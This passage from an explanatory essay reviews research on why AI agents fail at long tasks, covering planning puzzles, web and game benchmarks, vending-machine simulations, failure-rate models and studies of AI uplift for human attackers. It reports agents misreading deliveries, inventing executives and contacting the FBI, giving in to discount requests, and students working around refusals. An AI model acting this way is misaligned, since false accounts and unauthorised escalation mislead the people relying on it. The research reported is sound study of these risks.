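| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object d from object c |
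| Put down yellow | Succumb object d |
| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome object c from object a |

GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 puzzles with blocks (34%), but only 26 of 600 (4%) with the misleading names and 12 (2%) with random strings of characters. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success with blocks probably came more from matching familiar patterns than reasoning about the rules. In a companion study, 39 of 50 people solved a puzzle with ordinary blocks. An instruction like "feast object d from object c" would slow most people down too, so without a human score for the renamed version it is hard to know how much of the drop is specific to language models.

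Another of the tests comes closer to error recovery. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand lands on a random other block, and the model has to replan from there. GPT-4 succeeded 48% of the time. But the model is told about the change in this test, while the failures AutoGPT's users had seen were mostly cases of agents missing changes they hadn't been told about.

GPT-4's scores on these puzzles are out of date. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of those with misleading names. Some of what looked like a permanent inability to plan had disappeared within about eighteen months, though the lower score on puzzles with misleading names suggests that familiar words still helped.

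### Websites, research questions and servers

In 2023, researchers began to test agents on work that people do at computers. Zhou and colleagues built *WebArena* (2023), which contains working copies of sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. It has 812 tasks, and a program checks whether the agent left the site in the right state or found the right answer. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

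*GAIA* (Mialon and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions with short, definite answers that usually take several steps to find, such as reading a file and then looking something up. People answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly with plug-in tools that a person had chosen for each question. AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and chose its own actions, correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions and almost none of the rest. GPT-4 was supposed to be good at this kind of question, but here the answers were not in its training text or its prompt.

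ARC Evals, the team that had examined GPT-4 before its release and is now called METR, published a fuller set of tests that year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from simple searches to a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest ones, though they made some progress on others. A set of 12 tasks is better suited to a rough judgement about danger than to a percentage score. METR's time horizons come from later, larger sets of tasks.

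OpenAI reported 58% on *WebArena* for a web-browsing agent in January 2025, and 67% on *GAIA* for its research agent the following month. Agents have since improved a good deal, so these scores understate what current agents can do.

None of these three tests separately measures whether the model knew what to do. An agent that fails to cancel an order might not have known where shops put the cancel button, or might have known and clicked something else. A test can distinguish these cases only if the model has to answer a question about how to do the task as well as attempt it.

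### NetHack and the knowing-doing gap

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, ranging from a grid world that people master in seconds to NetHack, a 1980s dungeon game that takes them years. The games generate new levels each time, so a model can't succeed by remembering a solution. At each turn the model reads the rules, a description of its surroundings and its recent history, and replies with one action.

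Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6 out of 100 across the six games, and GPT-4o averaged 32.3. Every model did terribly in NetHack, where the score is the chance, estimated from records of human games, that a person who had got as far as the model did would go on to win. The best model there, o1-preview, averaged 1.6%. The best single run by any model reached the third level of the dungeon.

Paglieri and colleagues also gave seven models a short questionnaire about NetHack. It included questions about whether eating rotten food has consequences (it can blind or kill the player) and what happens to a player who climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends at once). GPT-4o answered that rotten food is very dangerous, but it often died from eating it in the game. Models that had answered the stairs question correctly also climbed those stairs shortly after starting the game. Paglieri and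 colleagues called this a "knowing-doing" gap.

The evidence is uneven across models. Both Gemini models gave the wrong answer about the stairs, so they left the dungeon out of ignorance. The questionnaire has five questions, and some concern situations that never came up in play. It also makes knowledge look more available than it was. A model can infer from the question "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food?" that there probably are, but it gets no such hint when it picks up an old apple during play. The wrongly dated contract in the conference example posed the same difficulty.

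Models also died from overeating when their instructions advised against it, so a missing reminder does not explain every failure.

Researchers still use *BALROG*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets it as an exercise in building agents that reflect on their mistakes, and describes some of its games as hard for language models. That description comes from the 2024 results, so it is not evidence about 2026 models.

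### Buttons with hidden rewards

A simpler game allows a much tighter test. A player has fifty presses to collect as much reward as possible from five coloured buttons, each of which gives a different average reward with some random variation. After five presses, red has returned 0.5, green 0.3 and then 0.24, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5, and the player hasn't tried yellow. A greedy player would press red again, but it is better to try yellow, because it might give more than red and there are 45 presses left in which to benefit.

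A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) turns this reasoning into arithmetic. It gives each button a score and presses the highest:

score = average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is how often the player has pressed this button, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for buttons the player has hardly tried. For an untried button, n is zero and the term has no upper limit, so yellow comes first.

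In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemma2 27B, a fairly small open model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them over 64 games of 50 presses. The model's calculation identified the right button in 87% of its replies. In those replies, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives the share of these greedy choices as 64% in one place and 58% in another.

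The Gemma2 result is stronger evidence than the NetHack questionnaire. In *BALROG*, the question and the action are in separate conversations, so a model might fail because nothing prompted it to recall the fact. Gemma2 worked out the answer and then acted differently within the same reply, with no long history to track or awkward tool to operate.

Schmied and colleagues found a cruder habit in the smallest version of the model, which has 2 billion parameters. The more often one button appeared in the history they showed it, the more likely it was to press that button, regardless of the reward. After many repetitions it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter version. They suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where continuing a pattern is usually the right prediction. It resembles Finance-GPT's repeated attempts to download the same article, though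 nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the game. The smallest one tried more of the buttons afterwards, and a bonus for pressing a new button helped further. Its average score at noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random also rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. But they had measured the gap between calculation and action in the 27B model, which they did not train, so the smaller models' better scores are only indirect evidence that training closes the gap.

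The study compared the models throughout with the UCB method, which is close to the best possible play. It did not test people, some of whom would probably also have kept pressing red, or any of the leading models of 2025. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but called for research to check this.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested agents on a much longer task than a game of fifty presses, a job made of easy steps that continues for months of simulated time. Their company, Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, wait for delivery, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time. The final score is cash plus the wholesale value of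 unsold stock.

Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, did it once for five hours through a chat window.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

On average, Claude beat the person easily, though in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But only one of its five runs ended with more cash than the $500 it started with, and that was not the run with the highest worth. Much of the value in that run was stock that kept accumulating because Claude ordered new drinks when the machine ran low instead of refilling it from storage.

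Backlund and Petersson's main finding is that all the models had runs that derailed, and that they rarely recovered. In Claude's shortest run, it wrongly treated an order as delivered and told its assistant program to fill the vending machine with goods that had not arrived. When this failed, it searched for a support team that does not exist instead of checking the delivery date. It then emailed imaginary executives about a "critical system failure" and announced that it was closing the business. When it was still charged the $2 daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

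One human run is too few to show how reliably people do this job, and someone less careful might also have gone broke. Still, comparing averages hides the occasional failures an employer would care about, because a shopkeeper who usually makes a good profit but sometimes shuts the shop after misreading a delivery note needs a supervisor.

Andon Labs and Anthropic then tried the idea with real goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to anyone who argued for one. Claude also showed the knowing-doing gap. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because almost all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within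 days.

Models have since become much better at running a simulated vending business. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, in which the job lasts a simulated year, and a variant in which several agents compete. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with about $8,000 on average, again starting with $500. *AutoVend* cautions that final totals reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

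### Poor tools, or a poor agent?

In a few cases, these tests measured the tools and instructions that researchers gave the models. Gemini scored zero on one *BALROG* game, a harmless one about cooking and exploring a house, because Google's software flagged the prompts as unsafe. In *WebArena*, the instructions said that some tasks might be impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the possible ones. Deleting that hint raised its score from 12% to 14%, which is the figure usually quoted.

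*BALROG* also used a minimal setup. Models saw only their last 16 observations and had to name an action immediately, except for o1-preview, which reasons before it replies. Paglieri and colleagues chose this setup as a simple baseline and invited others to submit better scaffolds, so the scores are a poor guide to the best those models could have done. But o1-preview could reason before acting and still made almost no progress in NetHack, so the lack of time to reason explains at most part of the models' difficulty.

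Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when the vending-machine agent broke down and when its visible history filled up. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had to use notes and a database for anything older, so if forgetting had caused the breakdowns, they should have begun around then. Claude also wrote itself a long summary every day but never reread any of them, although it had the tool to do so and using it was part of the job.

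The button game gives the objection its best support. When Schmied and colleagues had a program press every button once before the model took over, Gemma2 27B played almost as well as the UCB method. A few lines of code supplied the exploration that the model had not done on its own. This is very useful for building a working product, but less reassuring as a measurement of the model, because the programmer had to know in advance which behaviour was missing, and a task like organising a conference has no equivalent step.

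In December 2025, Anthropic described its second attempt at the shop. It switched to newer models, gave Claude better tools for tracking customers and stock, and added procedures that made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk Claude into bad deals. Because the models and tools changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. A few months earlier, other researchers had run a cleaner experiment that gave a model a correct plan and simple tools and tested only whether it carried out the plan.

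## Explanations of why long tasks stayed hard

Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran that experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), because researchers disagreed about why models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. Some thought the models could not reason, while Sinha and colleagues suspected that they could reason well enough but made mistakes carrying out the plan. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

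| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Small errors compound | Success falls by the same factor for every extra hour of work |
| Models execute badly, and their own mistakes mislead them | Failures occur even with a correct plan, and one mistake makes the next more likely |
| Planning is short-sighted | Runs go wrong at the start, and a good first step rescues them |
| Training includes little long work | Progress is fastest where developers can produce tasks and check results automatically |
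| Models lack lasting memory | An agent does no better at its tenth attempt at a job than at its first |
| Scaffolds are poor | The same model does much better in a better program |

Several of these can be true at once. A poor memory, for example, is one way to make errors.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that the agent completes half the time:

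n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Compounding errors would explain much of the gap between models' broad knowledge and their reliability on long tasks. With an error rate of one in ten, a bar exam candidate loses a tenth of the marks, but almost every attempt at a job with a hundred dependent steps fails.

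The formula also shows how the gap could close quickly. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes an exam score, but it lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues call slow progress on short tests an illusion. They took their assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who drew the opposite conclusion in a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token after another.

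Both readings assume that p stays the same throughout the task, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never corrects its errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and corrects none. People often make mistakes and still finish projects, so they presumably rely more on correcting errors than on avoiding them.

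### Ord's half-life

Because the number of steps in a real task is unknown, Toby Ord measured task length by the minutes a person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

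Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

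The mismatch is much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Some of this gap may be noise. In a January 2026 METR note, one of its researchers admitted having no idea whether the true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The lower bound of METR's interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, for which Ord's model predicts 35 minutes, not far from 27. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, so one or two lucky successes could move the estimate substantially. Noise is a poorer explanation for the other models, because most of their ratios also fall short.

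If the pattern is real, agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a constant rate implies. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more adjustable number, the shape:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if the shape k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, both agents and people become less likely to fail once they get through the start of a task, and the failure rate falls faster for people.

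A shape of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is nearer to METR's figure. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to that of humans, which would have explained why its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. However, the fit gave it about the same shape as other agents, and he wrote that this puzzled him.

### Tasks that differ in difficulty

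An agent can seem to get more reliable as it works even if its failure rate on each task never changes. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed at about 47% of one-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. A single constant failure rate would then predict 22% success on two-hour tasks, but the agent would achieve 44% because it would still complete most of the easier ones.

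Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the general result that a curve of the kind METR fits, however precisely measured, can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If failures are random slips, an agent should succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, whereas if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, it should nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others.

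Zhao cites Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail mainly through bad luck at one step among many.

Another reanalysis, Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), supports this by estimating how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For what was apparently Opus 4.5, his model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty, close to Ord's original prediction, and about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. A METR researcher replied that METR's own figure on newer data was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suspected that Moss had overestimated the variation in difficulty because many of the human times are rough guesses.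 People were timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

Zhao also used the repeated attempts to estimate whether failure rates rise or fall within a task. No model showed clear evidence of a fall, and the estimates for the five best models in METR's older data suggested a rise. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed, and all the estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. A rise could mean that earlier mistakes cause later ones, or that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues had done.

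### Carrying out a plan that somebody else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. If the total is 20 and the word is worth −7, the correct new total is 13.

Researchers tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth step, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, that result would mean about 95% accuracy per step, well below its accuracy on the first step. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required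 no extra knowledge.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as a run went on. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn.

Both causes mattered. With a perfect history, smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell as the number of errors rose, and large models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". One would expect it from a system trained to continue text, since a page of wrong answers usually continues with more wrong answers. AutoGPT's agents may have had the same problem.

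Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models that could think in writing before each answer were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to seek the right answer and not merely a likely continuation. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, which supports the second reason. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their work did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors.

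Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and recorded the largest batch each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, managed no more than six without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning to reason, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

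Adding numbers is very different from organising a conference. A spreadsheet can do it perfectly, there is only one correct plan, and the main score gives no credit for repairing an error. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary for long work but not sufficient. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including household tasks in a text game and online shopping. The experiment does show that a model can fail at a long task without any failure of knowledge or planning. Such failures were hard to isolate in earlier tests.

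Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a different pattern of errors in two puzzles, again with the correct strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves discs between three pegs, errors were rare and evenly spread. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping, the models got nearly every move right but failed at a few particular positions more than half the time. The hard positions mostly differed between models, so the puzzle itself does not explain them.

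Asking the model for each move several times and taking the majority answer can correct random slips, but not a mistake the model makes consistently at one position. Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed, since a bad move often leads to a visible contradiction soon afterwards. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, whereas asking for one move at a time failed beyond 143.

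### Short-sighted planning

A model that carries out every step correctly can still follow a bad plan. In the conference example, an assistant might pay a deposit on the cheapest hall on Monday morning, before the speaker has said which day she can come. The choice looks good until the problem appears on Tuesday.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this is the usual way in which language-model agents fail. They used questions that an agent answers by following a chain of links through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The network always contained a path to the answer. They compared three ways of choosing a path with the same model, LLaMA 3.1 8B:

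- *Greedy choice.* The agent takes the link that scores best at the current step.
- *Beam search.* It keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths instead of one.
- *Lookahead.* It tries out what follows each link before choosing.

As the required path got longer, accuracy fell quickly for the greedy agent and for the method that kept several paths, and more slowly with lookahead. The greedy agent often chose a link that scored well at first but did not lead toward the goal, and it rarely recovered. Keeping several paths helped only a little, because the right path might score badly at the start and be discarded before its value became clear.

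The best evidence that the first choice caused the failures came from experiments that changed that choice. The three methods did about equally well when Wang, Wu and colleagues forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the forced step was tempting but wrong. They also built a planning program that looks ahead and reconsiders after each action. The small LLaMA model with this program often beat GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

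They conclude that reasoning and planning are different abilities, and that better reasoning alone will not produce good long-term plans. The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. They define reasoning as picking the action with the best immediate score, but a reasoning model can write out the consequences of several options before it acts. Their proof that greedy choices can be arbitrarily bad is about the worst possible environment, which may be unlike most real jobs. LLaMA 3.1 8B was also a small model, even in 2024. o1-preview's improvement on block puzzles suggests that training can teach a good deal of planning.

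Short-sighted planning cannot explain the failures in the adding task, which required no planning. But it resembles Gemma2's tendency to press the best button it had tried so far, and the two problems may have the same cause.

### Few examples and rare rewards

Another explanation is that training gave models little chance to learn persistence by imitation, because published text mostly leaves out the false starts and repairs in long projects.

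Reinforcement learning can give a model the practice it lacks, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. On a task of 100 dependent steps with a reward at the end, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000, so training has almost nothing to reward. At 99% per step, it finishes more than one attempt in three. Karpathy's early web agent pressed keys at random, so it almost never succeeded.

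The same calculation predicts a long period of little progress on long tasks, then fast progress once models are reliable enough at individual steps. This fits what happened fairly well, although other explanations, including the compounding formula itself, also allow for a sudden acceleration.

Long tasks have two further disadvantages in training. A single reward at the end of eight hours does not show which of the thousands of actions led to it. A developer could also run many ten-minute attempts for the cost of one eight-hour attempt. In 2020, Cotra had worried about the cost of slow feedback.

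If training is the main cause, agents should be much better at some kinds of long task than at others, and they are. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Models may also be bad at reading screens, so training on long tasks may not explain the whole difference. But Ord's model would need a separate half-life for each field, and it doesn't explain why the half-lives should differ.

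*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives more direct evidence from a review of 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given. Agents are also hardest to train under these conditions.

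### Memory and learning on the job

Patel argued in 2025 that the most important missing ability was learning on the job, an issue also raised in his interviews with Karpathy and Sutton. New employees are often not much use in their first month, but they become useful by learning how the office works, noticing what went wrong and changing what they do. A language model, however, starts each session with the same parameters. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but these contain only what someone thought to write down.

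An assistant that organised last June's conference might have learned that one venue never answers email and that the treasurer needs two weeks to approve a deposit. Neither fact is on the internet, so a bigger model with more pretraining would lack them too. Unlike most of the others, this explanation therefore predicts that agents will keep failing at jobs that depend on local knowledge even as they improve at self-contained tasks.

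METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so they provide little evidence about whether long tasks require lasting memory. Lack of lasting memory is also a weak explanation of why the agents of 2023 failed. GPT-4's time horizon was a few minutes, and a ten-minute programming task doesn't require a month of experience. Later models reached horizons of many hours while still starting each task from the same parameters, so learning on the job can't have been necessary for that progress, though it may be necessary for work that takes months.

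Memory within a single task is a separate problem. An agent may lose information that no longer fits in its context window, the text the model can read at once, or it may ignore information that is still there. A bigger window would solve only the first problem, and that problem does not seem to have derailed the vending-machine agents.

### Poor scaffolds

METR's comparison of scaffolds is evidence against blaming them for failures at general software work, but scaffolds have made a large difference in puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé compared two programs that both keep the model from reading an ever longer history. One restarts the model from the current position and lets it make any number of moves, while the other restarts it for every move. The second usually did better, so isolating the steps helped more than just shortening the text. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on harder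 puzzles when it could make several moves in a row, because a correct start helped it continue correctly. A scaffold designed around one model's weaknesses can therefore limit a later model's performance.

These programs worked because a drawing of the board contains everything the model needs for its next move. No such drawing exists for a half-organised conference, and it is hard to know on Monday that the date in an email will need to be kept for Wednesday. A poor scaffold may be most of the problem when a programmer can specify in advance what to carry over from one step to the next, but when nobody can, the model has to decide what to keep.

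### Counting the causes

Researchers have also tried to compare causes by reading failed runs and labelling what went wrong. The largest such effort here is HORIZON, described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 700 tasks involve websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot. The team lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

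As tasks grew longer, the success rate fell slowly at first and then collapsed. If each added subtask had an independent 90% chance of success, the rate would decline steadily, to 90%, 81%, 73% and so on. A sudden drop suggests that the subtasks interfere with each other or that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, as in the adding task. It could also mean that the added steps were harder. The point of collapse varied a lot between fields, coming after very few extensions on websites and later in databases.

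A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, which Wang, Bai and colleagues divided into two groups.

| Group | Types of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arising while the agent works | Missing a change in the environment; misreading the instructions; planning errors; building on earlier mistakes | 72.5% |
| Arising from the agent's design | Losing information from memory; ignoring a constraint that is still in the text; false assumptions | 27.5% |

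Planning errors, especially in breaking a job into parts, and the two kinds of memory failure made up much of the total. In one example, an agent had to buy a new product and correctly filtered out used ones, but after a long search it put a refurbished one in the basket, although the instruction was still in its context.

These shares are a rough guide at best. One failed run can involve several types of failure, and bad planning caused by a forgotten instruction could count under either group. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The language model scored 0.84 against one human, but this may mean only that its labels followed that person's habits. The paper also gives 3,100 both as the number of runs and as the number of failures.

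Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend better planning and memory methods. Their data cannot establish that conclusion, because counting how today's agents fail is not enough to determine which failures would disappear with the next model. Sinha and colleagues also found that bigger models lasted longer. HORIZON is more useful as evidence against any single explanation. Planning failures, memory failures and accumulated mistakes all appeared in all four fields, and fixing one kind would leave many of the others.

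### What reinforcement learning changed

Between 2024 and 2026, developers made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and time horizons rose steeply. Models, scaffolds and spending on computation all changed in the same years, so the timing alone does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the rise. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 better isolates its effect because both were trained from the same base model, though R1 also benefited from writing out its reasoning.

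Lack of practice gained the most support as an explanation during this period. It correctly implied that agents would improve most where results are easy to check, and that the same kind of model could learn to recover from errors once training rewarded recovery. Self-conditioning also explained earlier failures well, though reasoning models have largely overcome it in the one task where it has been carefully measured. Pessimistic predictions based on the compounding formula held up poorly. Errors do accumulate, but training made them less frequent and taught models to repair some of them, so models were not permanently limited to a few dozen steps.

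Short-sightedness now looks more like a weakness of particular models than a permanent property of language models. Poor scaffolds still explain some puzzles well, but they don't adequately explain the overall gap between models' broad knowledge and their reliability on long tasks.

Models still forget instructions during long runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an email agent that was told never to answer requests from outside the organisation but, after hundreds of routine messages, answered a polite outside request. Getting models to learn on the job is a larger problem, because rewarding a model for finishing separate tasks gives it no way to remember the previous one.

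Very high reliability is the least understood of the remaining problems. METR did not have enough data to estimate horizons at 95% success with confidence, and many jobs require a higher success rate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's original model gives a horizon of about 4 minutes at 99% success. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the same calculation gives 15 seconds. Ord now regards the 99% figures as deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

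## 2023 to 2026: human operators as the source of danger

An agent that fails half the time at a four-hour job is unreliable on its own, but someone who checks its work and restarts it when it goes wrong can still use it to get the job done, even if the job is a crime. Poor memory, compounding errors and short-sighted planning limit what a model can do alone. They give much less protection against an operator who sets the goal, keeps the work going and carries out the physical steps.

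### The operator argument

In Carlsmith's account, catastrophe requires advanced capability, planning in pursuit of objectives, and an understanding of what power would bring. According to the operator argument, the machine need not have all three. Someone who wants power or revenge can already plan and understands what power is for. If a model gives that person expert ability in biology, hacking or persuasion, the two together meet all three requirements, even though the model alone meets only the first.

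In ordinary work, the person may not have to add much. In the conference example, someone who kept a list of what still had to be done could have met the deadline while GPT-4 did all the writing and checking.

If the argument is right, serious danger could arrive once models have broad knowledge, years before they become reliable agents. Preventing models from having their own goals would not remove this danger, because a human operator wants an obedient model. But police and regulators would have more ways to stop human operators than autonomous agents, since people have to communicate, buy things and hide, and one person can direct only so many models at once.

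One objection is that people supply the goals and planning for any powerful technology. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning its use. Defenders of the argument reply that a single model covers many fields and costs almost nothing to copy. Another objection is that humanity could recover from most crimes, whereas Carlsmith was worried about a permanent loss of control. A person could in principle use AI to take power permanently, but that is far more plausible for a government than for a lone novice with a chatbot.

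The argument also doesn't show how much a model adds, which depends on what the person lacks. A model could help a lot if they lack only knowledge, but very little if they lack equipment, practice or patience. Researchers have tried to measure this uplift, mostly in biology.

### Plans on paper

RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI both published studies in January 2024. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had experts play malicious groups. Walsh (2024) describes the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fifteen teams of three each planned one of four kinds of biological attack. All the teams could use the internet. For each kind of attack, one team also had a chatbot and another team had a different chatbot.

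RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh thought the published wording might overstate the result, because the study tested only whether people could produce a plan. The study was also small, with one team per chatbot in each scenario, so one unusually good or bad team could hide a real difference or create a false one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people on narrower questions. The participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from.

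| Average gain from GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI also pointed out that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but missing a real danger would be the more serious mistake here.

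The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain therefore does not show that experts benefit more from a model.

Both studies tested finding and organising information, the part of the work that models do best, and found at most a small benefit over a search engine. But both used early models, and neither had participants carry out an experiment.

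### High scores and unfinished experiments

Models soon did much better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require looking at an image. The report ranks the Beam model among the best on the text questions, but this ranking excludes the image questions, which most resemble looking at a dish of cells.

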